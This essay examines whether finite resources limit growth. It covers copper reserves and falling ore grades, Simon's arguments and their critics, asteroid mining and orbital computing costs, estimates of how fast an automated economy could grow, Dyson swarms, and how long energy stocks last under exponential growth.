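| Year | Reserves (million tonnes) | Mine output (million tonnes) | Years of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 280 | 6 | 47 |
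| 2000 | 340 | 13 | 26 |
| 2010 | 630 | 16 | 39 |
| 2020 | 870 | 21 | 41 |
| 2025 | 980 | 23 | 43 |

Companies added more copper to their reserves than they mined, even though by the end of the period they were mining nearly four times as much each year as in 1970. Anyone who took the last column as a forecast in 1970 would have expected copper to run out by 2017.

Meanwhile, the ore became poorer. Ore mined in the United States contained nearly 2 per cent copper around 1910, about 0.9 per cent in 1950 and 0.6 per cent in 1970. In Chile, the largest copper producer, the average copper content fell from about 1 per cent in the mid-2000s to about 0.7 per cent around 2020. Flanagan reports that lower ore grades at several American mines held back production in 2025.

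Falling ore grades are ambiguous evidence of depletion, because better methods and higher prices also let companies mine ore they would once have left alone. The energy used per tonne of metal is a more direct measure. In 2016 Guiomar Calvo and colleagues found that copper grades at the mines they studied had dropped by about a quarter in ten years. Output rose by 30 per cent over that time and energy use by 46 per cent. Each tonne of copper therefore took about 12 per cent more energy, so better methods did not make up for depletion in that decade, at least.

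Beyond the reserves, Flanagan lists 1.5 billion tonnes of copper in identified deposits and an estimated 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones. Together they would last about 217 years at the present rate of mining, or about 74 years if mining kept growing by 2.5 per cent a year, its average since 1970.

The copper price averaged a record of about $4.80 a pound in 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Analysts mainly blamed uncertainty over American tariffs. The reserve estimate was the same as the year before, so the price was a poor measure of the copper left in the ground.

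### Simon's claim that resources are not finite

Simon drew a much larger conclusion than that metals had become cheaper. In a line that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2011) reproduces, he wrote that natural resources "are not finite in any meaningful economic sense". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want the services that materials provide, such as carrying a telephone call, and not the materials themselves.
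2. Inventors keep finding ways to get more service from each kilogram, or the same service from something else.
3. Nobody can know in advance what they will find, so nobody can say how much service a material will eventually provide.
4. A quantity that nobody can count even in principle is not finite in any useful sense.

He compared the supply to the points in a one-inch line (quoted in DBx, 2023). He also pointed out that drawing the boundary around the Earth leaves out resources in space (Econlib). He saw the whole dispute as one between people who think in terms of a closed system and those who think in terms of an open one (Cafe Hayek, 2018).

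The argument works well against forecasts that divide reserves by consumption. But not knowing where a limit lies is different from knowing that there isn't one. A one-inch line contains endlessly many points and is still an inch long. Likewise, a fixed amount of copper can provide services for ever only if the copper used each year keeps shrinking. Suppose people mined 1 per cent less every year. Their total use, however long they continued, would never exceed

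1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 100 times the first year's use.

Starting from 23 million tonnes, that comes to 2.3 billion tonnes, less than half of the copper that Flanagan lists. So Simon's conclusion is possible for copper, but only if use falls. His evidence was falling prices, which encourage people to use more, and copper mining has almost quadrupled since 1970.

Falling prices don't rule out a later rise either. In 1982 the economist Margaret Slade showed how the price of a metal could follow a U-shaped path, falling while technical progress outpaces depletion and rising once the best improvements have been made. The falling prices Simon saw are consistent with the early part of such a path. Prices indicate whether there is less of something than agents want, not whether the total is finite.

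### Georgescu-Roegen on energy and scattered matter

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen's objection, that economies irreversibly turn usable energy into waste heat, applies to Simon's argument too. He later extended it to matter. Coins and tyres wear away, and he believed the particles scatter too thinly for people ever to recover them all. If so, complete recycling is impossible, and even an economy that did not grow would slowly run out of usable materials.

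The usual reply is that the Earth receives a constant flow of usable energy from the sun and radiates waste heat into space, so the loss of usable energy on Earth need not accumulate. An agent with enough energy can also gather scattered atoms again. No accepted law of physics forbids complete recycling in a system with an outside source of energy, and living things have recycled most of their material for billions of years.

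The cost of recovering matter depends on how far it has spread. According to an article from the Cato Institute, the US Treasury lent 14,000 tons of silver to the Manhattan Project for electromagnets and got almost all of it back. That silver stayed together in the coils. Copper worn from a car's brake pads is harder to recover because it scatters. If people recover a share r of a metal after each use and the rest disperses into ordinary dust and rock, each kilogram is used 1/(1 − r) times on average, which is twice at 50 per cent recovery and a hundred times at 99 per cent.

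Melting enough ordinary rock to supply a year's copper would take more energy than humanity uses in a year, but only one part in 8,000 of the sunlight that strikes the Earth in that time. Dispersed material therefore takes a lot of energy to recover, but dispersal is not an absolute barrier, provided that people can collect sunlight on that scale. Georgescu-Roegen doubted they could, because he suspected that solar collectors would never yield enough energy to build their own replacements. He was wrong about this, since modern panels return the energy spent on making them within a few years and last for decades.

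### The mineralogical barrier

The geologist Brian Skinner pointed out that most atoms of scarce metals are trapped individually inside the crystals of common rock. Mines have so far worked only the tiny share of copper that forms its own minerals. As ore grades fall, the energy needed to extract each kilogram rises smoothly until those minerals run out. It then jumps, because only the trapped atoms are left, and prices might not reveal this jump in advance. Skinner called it the mineralogical barrier and placed it at a copper grade of around 0.1 per cent.

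At 50 parts per million, the crust contains about 1.3 quadrillion tonnes of copper, or 260,000 times as much as all the deposits Flanagan counts, discovered or not. If Skinner is right, nearly all of it lies behind the barrier. A century of steady prices would then not be reassuring, because those prices reflect only copper mined from the near side of the barrier. Geologists have too few measurements of rock with grades between ore and average crust to be sure how sharp the jump is.

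Harold Goeller and Alvin Weinberg, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave the best-known answer in *The Age of Substitutability* (1976). They argued that people would never need to cross the barrier, because they could switch to practically inexhaustible materials such as iron, aluminium, glass and cement. Living standards would then depend mainly on the price of energy. Flanagan's list of substitutes for copper gives small-scale examples of this switch, such as aluminium in car radiators and plastic in water pipes.

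Goeller and Weinberg made exceptions for phosphorus, some trace elements that crops need, and fossil fuels as a source of carbon and hydrogen. Substitution works well for structures and wires but poorly for nutrients. In 2015, Thomas Graedel and colleagues assessed 62 metals and found that none had excellent substitutes for all its major uses, and that about a dozen had inadequate substitutes or none for their main uses. They were judging present technology, however, and an agent has more choices over a century than over a decade.

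### Whether minds are the scarce input

If knowledge keeps materials cheap, the limit might be the supply of people who produce it. Simon noticed that wages were rising while the prices of materials were not, and concluded that people were becoming scarcer even as their numbers grew. Kenny develops this point for the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, citing a World Bank estimate for 2018. Farmland, minerals and other natural capital made up 6 per cent of the world's capital in that estimate, while human capital, the value of people's skills, made up 64 per cent.

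Kenny argues that this supply is now close to its peak. The world is producing fewer new workers, researchers are getting older, and each has more to learn before reaching the frontier of knowledge. Discoveries per researcher appear to be falling. He recommends giving many more people the chance to innovate and considers what artificial intelligence might contribute.

The 6 per cent figure values natural resources at market prices, and something essential can be cheap because it is plentiful, so the figure does not show that resources are unimportant. Losing all farmland would cost far more than its share of the world's capital. Kenny's argument about innovation is a more serious problem for Simon's position. Skill has kept up with depletion during two centuries in which population and education both grew quickly. If new ideas arrive more slowly while ore grades keep falling, depletion could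 outpace skill, even though the crust holds as much metal as ever.

### From one planet to a star

The Cato Institute article extends Simon's argument to space. It predicts that people will get far more matter and energy from asteroids and planets long before they use up the Earth's crust, and will make any elements they lack by fusion, with knowledge as the only limit. The price record offers little support for extrapolating this far, because copper mining has doubled only about five times since 1900, while human power use would have to double about 44 times to equal the sun's output.

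Mining conditions on asteroids would also be different. Copper ore exists on Earth because hot water moved through the crust and left metal behind in concentrated deposits, which never happened on most asteroids. Miners on Earth could also rely on free air, nearby water and customers within reach by ship. Nobody has yet sold a tonne of metal from an asteroid, so there is no price to show whether better techniques are making up for the distance.

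## How fast resources beyond Earth could be brought into use

Nobody sells asteroid metal, so the best evidence of what material from space costs comes from the few missions that have brought some back.

| Mission | Source | Mass returned | Year of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, six landings (US) | Moon | 382 kg | 1969–1972 |
| Luna 16, 20 and 24 (Soviet Union) | Moon | 0.3 kg | 1970–1976 |
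| Chang'e 5 and 6 (China) | Moon | 3.7 kg | 2020, 2024 |
| Hayabusa (Japan) | Asteroid Itokawa | Under 1 milligram | 2010 |
| Hayabusa2 (Japan) | Asteroid Ryugu | 5.4 g | 2020 |
| OSIRIS-REx (US) | Asteroid Bennu | 121.6 g | 2023 |

The three asteroid sample missions took six or seven years each and returned 127 grams in total. NASA spent about $1.2 billion on one of them, OSIRIS-REx, or nearly $10 million per gram. Apollo's rocks cost about $680,000 per gram in 2020 dollars if you count the whole cost of the programme, though its main purpose was to land people on the Moon. These costs don't predict the cost of mining, because a mining company would aim for tonnes of material rather than clean samples.

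No private company has yet mined an asteroid. Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries, two American firms founded to do so, had both been sold by 2019 without reaching one. AstroForge, a Californian start-up, launched a small probe towards a near-Earth asteroid in February 2025 and lost contact with the probe soon afterwards.

### The price of launch

Engadget's *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers* (2026) puts the price of a SpaceX Falcon 9 launch at about $74 million. The rocket can carry about 17.5 tonnes to low orbit when its first stage is recovered, so a full load costs about $4,200 per kilogram. The Space Shuttle, which last flew in 2011, cost more than ten times as much per kilogram.

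The minimum energy needed to reach orbit costs far less than a launch. A kilogram in low orbit has about 33 megajoules (MJ) more energy than it had on the ground, which is about a dollar's worth of electricity. A Falcon 9 burns some 155 tonnes of kerosene, which releases nearly 400 MJ per kilogram of payload, about 12 times the minimum. Even that fuel is a small part of the $74 million launch price. Most of the price covers preparing the rocket and building it, including the part that is thrown away, so reusing more of it could make launches much cheaper.

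### Computers in orbit

The largest current plans for using resources beyond Earth are to collect sunlight, with no mining. A satellite orbiting above the line between day and night can stay in full sunlight almost all the time. It receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, seven times the average over day and night at a sunny site on the ground.

In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud put a single Nvidia H100 chip into orbit and later used it there to train a small language model. Google launched its first AI server satellite in October 2026, but Engadget reports that it can run for only 15 minutes at a time. *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (Jewett, 2026) describes a deal to launch more of Google's satellites on a larger rocket. According to Engadget, that launch will happen in early 2029 at the soonest, and each satellite will have about the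 capacity of one data-centre rack.

SpaceX's plan is much larger. The US government authorised the company in November 2026 to launch up to a million satellites, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). Each would have an average computing power of 175 kilowatts, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026). A million of them would total 175 gigawatts, about three times the average electricity use of all the world's data centres in 2025, but less than 1 per cent of the energy humans use.

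SpaceX's licence requires half the satellites to be in orbit by 2038 and the rest by November 2040. If SpaceX only just met the first deadline, it would have to launch nearly 700 satellites a day to meet the second. The regulator declined to judge whether the plan makes commercial sense.

According to Jewett (2026), in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, Nvidia has redesigned one of its computing platforms for space with SpaceX's help. It weighs about 500 kilograms and its first launch is planned for 2027, according to UNN's *Nvidia and SpaceX are preparing to send a supercomputer into space* (2026). A million of them would weigh 500,000 tonnes, or about 29,000 full Falcon 9 loads. SpaceX is counting on Starship, which is designed to carry over 100 tonnes per launch.

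Using free sunlight to run computers in orbit does not yet save enough on electricity to cover the cost of launching them. Launching 500 kilograms at the Falcon 9 price costs about $2.1 million, while 175 kilowatts of power on the ground for five years costs roughly $600,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The satellite also needs solar panels, radiators and a frame, which add to the launch cost. Google's engineers estimated in 2025 that orbital computing could compete on energy costs if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, one-twentieth of the present price, which they thought possible by the mid-2030s.

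The companies also want to build in orbit because building on the ground is getting harder. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, reports that voters in ten US states backed restrictions on data centres in November 2026. Rick Ward, whose company OrbitsEdge builds small computers for satellites, said at the same event that orbital computing still costs far more than computing on Earth. He expects small uses first, such as analysing a satellite's own pictures on board before sending down the results. Brandon Lucia, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University quoted by Engadget, thinks going from one satellite to a large network will take years and enormous sums of money.

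### Getting rid of heat

On the ground, air and water carry away a computer's waste heat, but in space a machine can only radiate it. A flat panel that radiates from both sides gives off

2εσT⁴ watts per square metre,

where T is the panel's temperature, σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε is a measure of how well the surface radiates, about 0.9 for a good coating. At 300 K the result is 827 watts per square metre. Saxena cites a figure of 13,000 square feet of panel per megawatt, which works out almost exactly the same. Sunlight and the Earth's own warmth would reduce it somewhat.

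A 175-kilowatt satellite therefore needs about 210 square metres of radiator. That is less than half the area of its solar panels, which at 25 per cent efficiency would cover over 500 square metres. A hotter radiator, at 350 K, would need only 115 square metres, if the chips could tolerate the warmer coolant.

Cooling adds weight to an orbital computer but does not make one impossible. If the radiator weighed 5 kilograms per square metre, one running at 300 K would weigh about a tonne, twice as much as the computer. The International Space Station's main cooling system can shed about 70 kilowatts, and each satellite would need two and a half times that capacity on average.

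Even at full size, SpaceX's network would get its energy from space but all its matter from Earth. To grow far beyond that, an agent would need material already in space.

### Murphy's argument that space resources are stranded

Murphy argued in *Stranded Resources* (2011) that it takes too much energy to move such material between orbits. Space travel requires changes of speed, which engineers call delta-v, and a rocket gets them by throwing propellant backwards:

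delta-v = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass).

A rocket's starting mass grows exponentially with the total change of speed it needs (delta-v), multiplying by about 2.7 each time the delta-v rises by the exhaust speed. Chemical rockets have exhaust speeds of 3 to 5 kilometres per second (km/s), and Murphy puts the delta-v for a trip to the asteroid belt at about 20 km/s.

His most vivid example is Titan, a moon of Saturn with lakes of methane. A tanker that burned its own cargo on the way to the inner solar system would arrive with about 0.1 per cent of it left. Scooping fuel from Jupiter would be worse. A ship skimming the planet's clouds would have to travel at 42 km/s, and bringing a kilogram of methane up to that speed would take 885 MJ. Burning it would release only 54 MJ, even if supplying the oxygen took no energy.

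The figure of 20 km/s for the asteroid belt stands up to a check. Suppose a spacecraft takes the most economical path to an asteroid 2.7 times as far from the sun as the Earth is:

1. Reaching low orbit takes about 9.5 km/s, which includes losses to gravity and air resistance.
2. The craft must leave the Earth's neighbourhood 6.2 km/s faster than the Earth itself moves. Energies add here, not speeds, so the engine needs to supply √(10.9² + 6.2²) − 7.7 = 4.8 km/s, where 10.9 is the escape speed at that height and 7.7 is the speed in orbit.
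3. Matching the asteroid's speed on arrival takes another 4.8 km/s.

The total is 19.1 km/s. Murphy also gives about 20 km/s for landing on Mars, which is too high because a lander can brake in Mars's atmosphere and needs only about 14 km/s.

An agent's choice of asteroid and engine determines whether this strands the material. The next table gives the propellant needed to move each kilogram of cargo, ignoring the ship's mass. A chemical engine burning hydrogen and oxygen expels exhaust at about 4.4 km/s. An ion engine, which uses electricity to accelerate charged atoms, can reach 30 km/s.

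| Delta-v | Chemical engine | Ion engine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 km/s (the easiest near-Earth asteroids) | 0.05 kg | 0.007 kg |
| 1 km/s | 0.26 kg | 0.03 kg |
| 5 km/s (Murphy's asteroid) | 2.1 kg | 0.18 kg |
| 10 km/s | 8.7 kg | 0.40 kg |
| 20 km/s | 93 kg | 0.95 kg |

Murphy considered a cube-shaped metal asteroid one kilometre across, with a mass of 10¹³ kilograms, in an orbit from which a velocity change of 5 km/s would bring it to Earth. He found that a chemical rocket would need about twice the asteroid's mass in fuel, and that a solar sail the size of Egypt would take 350 years. His sail estimate assumes that the sail absorbs light. A reflective sail would get twice the push but still take 175 years.

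Asteroid material could be moved in loads much smaller than a cubic kilometre. A 2012 study for the Keck Institute for Space Studies in California proposed retrieving a 500-tonne boulder from an easily reached orbit and placing it near the Moon. The spacecraft would weigh about 18 tonnes at launch, mostly xenon for its ion engine, and would return about 27 times its own launch mass. The estimated cost was $2.6 billion, or about $5,200 per kilogram of rock. NASA later planned a smaller version but cancelled it in 2017.

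Ion engines push so weakly that a trip from the main belt takes years and requires a total delta-v of nearly 12 km/s, more than a stronger engine would need. They use about 80 MJ of electricity to change the speed of a kilogram of cargo by 5 km/s, some 70 per cent more than the best smelting cells use to make a kilogram of aluminium. Factories produce only about 60 tonnes a year of xenon, the usual propellant, so regular shipments would need a more common one.

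### Using material where it lies

Murphy assumed that the material has to come to Earth or to a customer near it. An agent that works at the asteroid avoids most of that transport. Even an agent that needs supplies near Earth may do better with rock from a small body, because weak gravity makes the body easy to leave. *An Asteroid Resource Map for Near Earth space* (2011) points out that asteroid material could in principle reach a high, loosely bound Earth orbit with less energy than material lifted from the Earth or the Moon.

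Fuel is the most likely first product. Radar measurements suggest that craters near the Moon's north pole hold at least 600 million tonnes of ice, which a factory could split into hydrogen and oxygen. Carrying a kilogram from there to a staging point near the Moon takes a velocity change of about 2.5 km/s, which uses about 0.8 kilograms of propellant. Under the rocket equation, the propellant a ship needs grows exponentially with its total velocity change. Refuelling on the way avoids much of this growth because the ship never has to carry all its fuel at once.

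So far, the only production of materials from resources beyond Earth has been a test on Mars. Between 2021 and 2023, an instrument called MOXIE, aboard NASA's Perseverance rover, made 122 grams of oxygen from the carbon dioxide in the Martian air. No mission has yet mined lunar ice.

Murphy's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that space will supply bulk materials to people on Earth. It applies much less to agents that live and build where the material is, though they would still need factories, which are heavy.

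### Factories that copy themselves

A rocket that delivered 100 tonnes of machinery every day would take 66 trillion years to deliver the mass of the asteroid belt. If a 100-tonne factory could instead build copies of itself from local rock, and the number of factories doubled every year, it would take 54 doublings, or 54 years, to turn the whole belt into factories.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the 1940s. In 1980 a team convened by NASA designed a 100-tonne "seed" factory for the Moon that was supposed to copy itself in a year, but nobody has built one.

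The hardest requirement is that the factory make all of its own parts. Suppose it could make everything except the most intricate components, such as computer chips, and these made up a thousandth of its mass. Growing to a billion tonnes would then require importing a million tonnes from Earth, twice the weight of all the computers in SpaceX's plan. Growing to the mass of the asteroid belt would require importing 2.4 × 10¹⁵ tonnes. The factory would need far fewer launches than if all its parts came from Earth, but it would still depend on them.

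### Binder's estimate for an automated economy

The best data on how fast industry could copy itself come from Earth. Damon Binder, a researcher at the American grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used them in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Binder assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the work humans do at a competitive cost, would soon be able to control robots. Factories today are of little use without people to staff them. If factories could also build their own robot workers, most of their output could go into building more factories.

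His estimate uses input–output tables, in which the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Together with records of the equipment each industry owns, these tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to produce more of each. Von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest steady growth such a system can sustain if it reinvests everything. To grow that fast, the economy would need far more machine tool production and far fewer restaurants.

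The result depends on how intensively the factories run and on their power source. Output growing at a rate of g per year doubles every 0.69/g years.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Factories at emergency output, with construction delays and costlier mining | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, but running every hour of the week | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Emergency output, no delays, no offices or other buildings for people | 1.15 | 7 months |
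| As in the row above, but all-electric and powered by today's solar farms | 0.48 | 17 months |
| As in the 1.15 row, but with free energy | 1.5 | 6 months |

The cost of the robots would do little to slow growth. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would barely slow growth. *The Industrial Explosion* uses other methods and tentatively reaches a similar estimate, that self-copying robots could double in number in about a year with current physical technology.

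These speeds apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has few suitable robots and not enough machine tools to build them quickly. Binder estimates that electricity generation would first double in about four years, then double again in two.

### Energy payback time

Solar power slows the automated economy's growth because panels take so long to produce the energy used to make them, a delay called the energy payback time. If each new watt of capacity takes E joules to build, an economy with P watts that put all its power into expansion could add P/E watts every second, so its growth rate could never exceed 1/E. For example, if a panel takes 100 MJ to build and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days, and capacity can't double in less than about a week.

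Binder's series of articles includes a design for a solar grid that would pay back its energy as fast as possible. It uses the plastic solar film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts only a year. In a fast-growing economy, a panel that lasts for decades wastes energy, because within a few years it would supply only a tiny share of the power. The payback time works out as follows:

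1. A sunny site receives 200 watts per square metre on average. At 25 per cent efficiency, and with a fifth lost to dust, heat and wiring, the film delivers 40 watts.
2. Making a square metre of film takes about 4.1 MJ, or 0.1 MJ for each of those watts. The film alone therefore pays back its energy in a little over a day.
3. Batteries for the night, converters and a 1,000-kilometre power line raise the total to 0.9 MJ per watt, mostly for metal in the line and the electrical equipment. The payback time is now 10.4 days.

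If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy to produce, the figure would fall to 3.4 days. So present materials would allow very fast growth, and most of the improvement over today's panels comes from using less material.

The factories that make the grid also take energy to build. Normally this hardly matters, since a smelter spreads its own cost over decades of metal. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, most smelters are only weeks old and have made little metal so far. Including the factories, the growth rate g per day has to satisfy

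10.4g + 154g² = 1,

where the second term is the cost of young factories. The solution is about 0.054 a day, which means doubling every 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building factories raise this to 16 days. With factories as heavy as today's, it would be about a month.

### Construction delays

Delays matter more the faster an economy grows, because material tied up in an unfinished building could have been multiplying elsewhere. In a simple model with one kind of machine, the growth rate g satisfies

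g = r × e^(−gL),

where r is the rate without delays and L is the delay in years. With r at 1.15, a three-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 7 months to 9, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 18.

Many factories now take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished one in Shanghai in 168 days. Some delays have physical causes. Concrete needs time to harden, furnace linings crack if heated too quickly, refining copper with electricity takes about a week, and solar panels produce no power at night.

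### Which elements would run short first

The fast solar grid would use up some elements long before others. For each element, the last column gives the power at which the grid would contain all of today's reserves. Humans now use about 20 terawatts (TW).

| Element | Needed per 100 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves used up at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | At most 0.19 | 60 TW |
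| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.24 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 25.9 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88.4 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 2,750 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

Caesium and iodine, both used in the film's light-absorbing layer, run short after fewer than two doublings, but neither shortage has to stop growth. Seawater contains over 10,000 times as much iodine as the reserves do, and other solar cells need no caesium. Reserves also grow as people look for more. Land is a firmer limit. Covering all of it with this film would yield about 6,000 TW, which is eight doublings from present use. An automated economy that doubled every 16 days would need more room in a little over four months.

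### Objections to the fast estimates

The doubling time of about two weeks applies to the power grid, not the whole economy. Making energy free would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder's series does not show that chips and robots, which have long supply chains, could double in weeks. Some of its readers expect chip production to become the bottleneck after a few doublings.

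The input–output tables record how American firms produced things in 2017. They average many processes in dollar terms, so they can fail to show that everything depends on one scarce machine. The simplest objection is that some work may be impossible to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the others could take it on, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. This assumes the freed workers could learn the remaining task.

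Some critics also ask who would buy so much output, since an economy that doubles every year soon produces more than its people can use. Binder answers that countries and firms would reinvest to keep up with their rivals, and that a government that banned the machines would lose ground to one that allowed them. This is a prediction about politics, and the tables provide no evidence for it. Grilo (2026) argues more generally in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

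The estimates are also for an economy on Earth, with air, water and concentrated ores. No input–output table exists for industry on an asteroid. In space, collectors would get seven times as much sunlight and need no batteries for the night. But the film is mostly plastic, which requires carbon and hydrogen, and ultraviolet light and radiation would damage it faster.

### Building a Dyson swarm

If industry in space could copy itself, it could eventually surround the sun with collectors. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg proposed to build them out of Mercury, which is close to the sun and has no air to get in the way of launches. Their machines start with one square kilometre of solar collectors, use some of the power to shoot material off the planet, and turn it into more collectors. They assume that:

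- collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power, a tenth of which goes into launching material;
- half of Mercury's mass is suitable for building;
- five years pass between mining the material and switching on the new collector;
- machines do all the work without human help.

On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of the material leaving in the last four.

Nearly all of the 31 years comes from the five-year delay. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 9,100 watts per square metre, of which each square metre of collector supplies 300 watts for launching. Half of Mercury, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to about 4 kilograms per square metre. Launching the 8 kilograms of planet needed for each square metre takes about 70 MJ, which one square metre of collector supplies in less than three days. In five years, that square metre could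 therefore launch material for hundreds more, and about six such rounds would be enough.

Waste heat would greatly slow the last few years of dismantling Mercury. Lifting all of the planet out of its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Spread over four years, that is nearly 200 million watts for each square metre of its surface. If just 1 per cent of that power became heat at the surface, the ground would reach about 2,400 K, far above the melting point of rock. Keeping the surface at 700 K, roughly its present noon temperature, would stretch the work to more than 500 years, unless the machines could shed the heat some other way.

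Thinner collectors would avoid most of this problem. At 100 grams per square metre, like Binder's film, a complete swarm would need only 1.3 per cent of Mercury, and launching that much within the same heat limit would take about 12 years. But each collector would have to survive light nearly seven times as intense as at Earth, and a film that lasted only a year would need constant replacement.

Later designs are mostly smaller. In 2022 Jack Smith proposed using an electromagnetic gun on Mars to launch billions of small collectors, and estimated that they could match humanity's power use within 50 years of the start of construction. In 2025 Ian Marius Peters examined a shell of silicon solar cells about twice as far from the sun as the Earth. A full shell would reflect and radiate so much heat inwards that the Earth would become uninhabitable. A partial shell that turned 4 per cent of the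 sun's output into electricity would warm the Earth by less than 3 K, but it would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, over fifty times the mass of the asteroid belt.

### How much of this anyone has done

Some of the steps from today's missions to a swarm are much better tested than others. In the table, "known physics" means that established physical laws allow the step and engineers can calculate its performance, but nobody has done it at the required scale.

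| Step | Furthest anyone has gone | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Return asteroid material | 121.6 grams in one mission | Shown, in tiny amounts |
| Make a useful substance from local material | 122 grams of oxygen on Mars | Shown, in tiny amounts |
| Compute with sunlight in orbit | Single satellites | Shown, on a small scale |
| Shed hundreds of kilowatts from one satellite | About 70 kilowatts on the space station | Known physics |
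| Tow a 500-tonne boulder with ion engines | Ion engines have driven probes to asteroids | Known physics |
| Make a solar grid that repays its energy in days | Small laboratory cells of the right type | Known physics, but the lifetime is assumed |
| Run an entire industry without people | Partly automated factories | Assumed |
| Build a factory in space that makes all its own parts | None | Assumed |
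| Dismantle a planet | None | Assumed |

Bacteria can copy themselves in as little as 20 minutes, so self-copying breaks no physical law. But a bacterium builds itself from a few dozen kinds of small molecules in water, while a factory on an asteroid would have to make motors, bearings, furnaces and chips from raw rock. Until someone builds a factory that can copy itself this way, industry in space can grow only as fast as rockets bring it parts from Earth.

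## Growth against finite stocks, and the far future

If a factory in space could copy itself, industry there would no longer depend on rockets from Earth, and its growth would start to use up the supply of matter and energy. How long the supply lasts depends much more on how fast an agent grows than on how much there is.

### How long a stock lasts

Suppose an agent uses D joules of energy a year, and its use grows at a steady rate r. After t years it uses D e^(rt) a year, and its total use so far is

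(D / r) × (e^(rt) − 1).

The stock, R, runs out when this total equals R. Solving for t gives

t = ln(rR/D + 1) / r.

The deuterium in the sea would last 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use, so R/D is 25 billion years. If use grows by 3 per cent a year,

t = ln(0.03 × 25,000,000,000 + 1) / 0.03 = 20.4 / 0.03 ≈ 680 years.

At 15 per cent annual growth, the deuterium would last about 150 years. Finding more would add little time, because how long it lasts depends on the logarithm of the stock. Ten times as much deuterium would last only 77 years longer at 3 per cent growth and 15 years longer at 15 per cent. The supply would also run out suddenly. At 3 per cent growth, half the deuterium would still be in the sea 23 years before it ran out.

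An agent can't use up a flow, but its growth has to stop when its use equals the flow. For the sun's output, L, that happens at

t = ln(L/D) / r.

The sun's output is 19 trillion times present human energy use. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would equal the sun's entire output after about 1,000 years. At 15 per cent a year, this would take about 200 years.

Robert Nachtrieb of the MIT Sloan business school and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin created this model. Blue Origin would profit if people decided they needed energy from space. The table gives the years until growth reaches each limit in the model.

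| Limit | 1% a year | 3% a year | 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight striking the Earth | 910 | 300 | 60 |
| Waste heat brings the Earth to 100 °C | 1,000 | 330 | 67 |
| All the deuterium in the sea | 1,930 | 680 | 150 |
| The sun's whole output | 3,060 | 1,020 | 200 |
| Expansion at the speed of light | 4,360 | 1,340 | 240 |

The formula's results are close to an independent estimate. Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, assumed growth of 2 per cent a year and found that people would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after 466 years and the sun's whole output after 1,533. The formula gives 453 and 1,529 years.

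The growth rates are less certain. World energy use has grown by about 2.1 per cent a year since 1964. The 15 per cent rate is the recent growth in data centres' electricity use, which Nachtrieb and Smith attribute to artificial intelligence. Data centres used only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 0.25 per cent of all energy. The last column applies the 15 per cent rate to all energy use from the first year, so its dates are about 40 years too early. When Nachtrieb and Smith simulated demand from data centres separately from other demand, the deuterium ran out in about 2200.

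These dates show when growth at a given rate must have stopped, but they aren't forecasts, because it could stop much sooner. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow the growth of AI, including expensive electricity, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training text.

### Waste heat

People could not use up the deuterium on this schedule if they burned it on Earth. At 3 per cent growth, they would release 1.5 × 10²² watts by the final year, almost 90,000 times the sunlight striking the planet. To radiate that much heat, the ground would have to reach about 4,800 K, not far below the temperature of the sun's surface.

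The waste-heat limit follows from a balance between the heat the Earth radiates and the heat it receives:

4πR²σT⁴ = absorbed sunlight + D e^(rt).

Here R is the Earth's radius, T its temperature and σ the constant 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ from the radiator formula. Nachtrieb and Smith put the limit at 373 K, the boiling point of water. Their figures imply a starting temperature of about 255 K, the Earth's temperature if it had no greenhouse gases. Starting from the real average of 288 K would bring the date forward by about 20 years at 3 per cent growth. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), Murphy made a simple allowance for greenhouse gases and found that energy use growing by 2.3 per cent a year would boil water at the surface in just over 400 years.

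The planet would become unpleasant long before that. Dutil and Dumas set their limit at 1 watt of waste heat per square metre, somewhat less than the warming effect of greenhouse gases when they wrote. They convert this to 127 terawatts (TW) by multiplying by the area of the disc that the Earth presents to the sun. They should have used the Earth's whole surface, which is four times as large and gives a limit of about 510 TW. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year from today's 20 TW, it would reach that limit in about 108 years.

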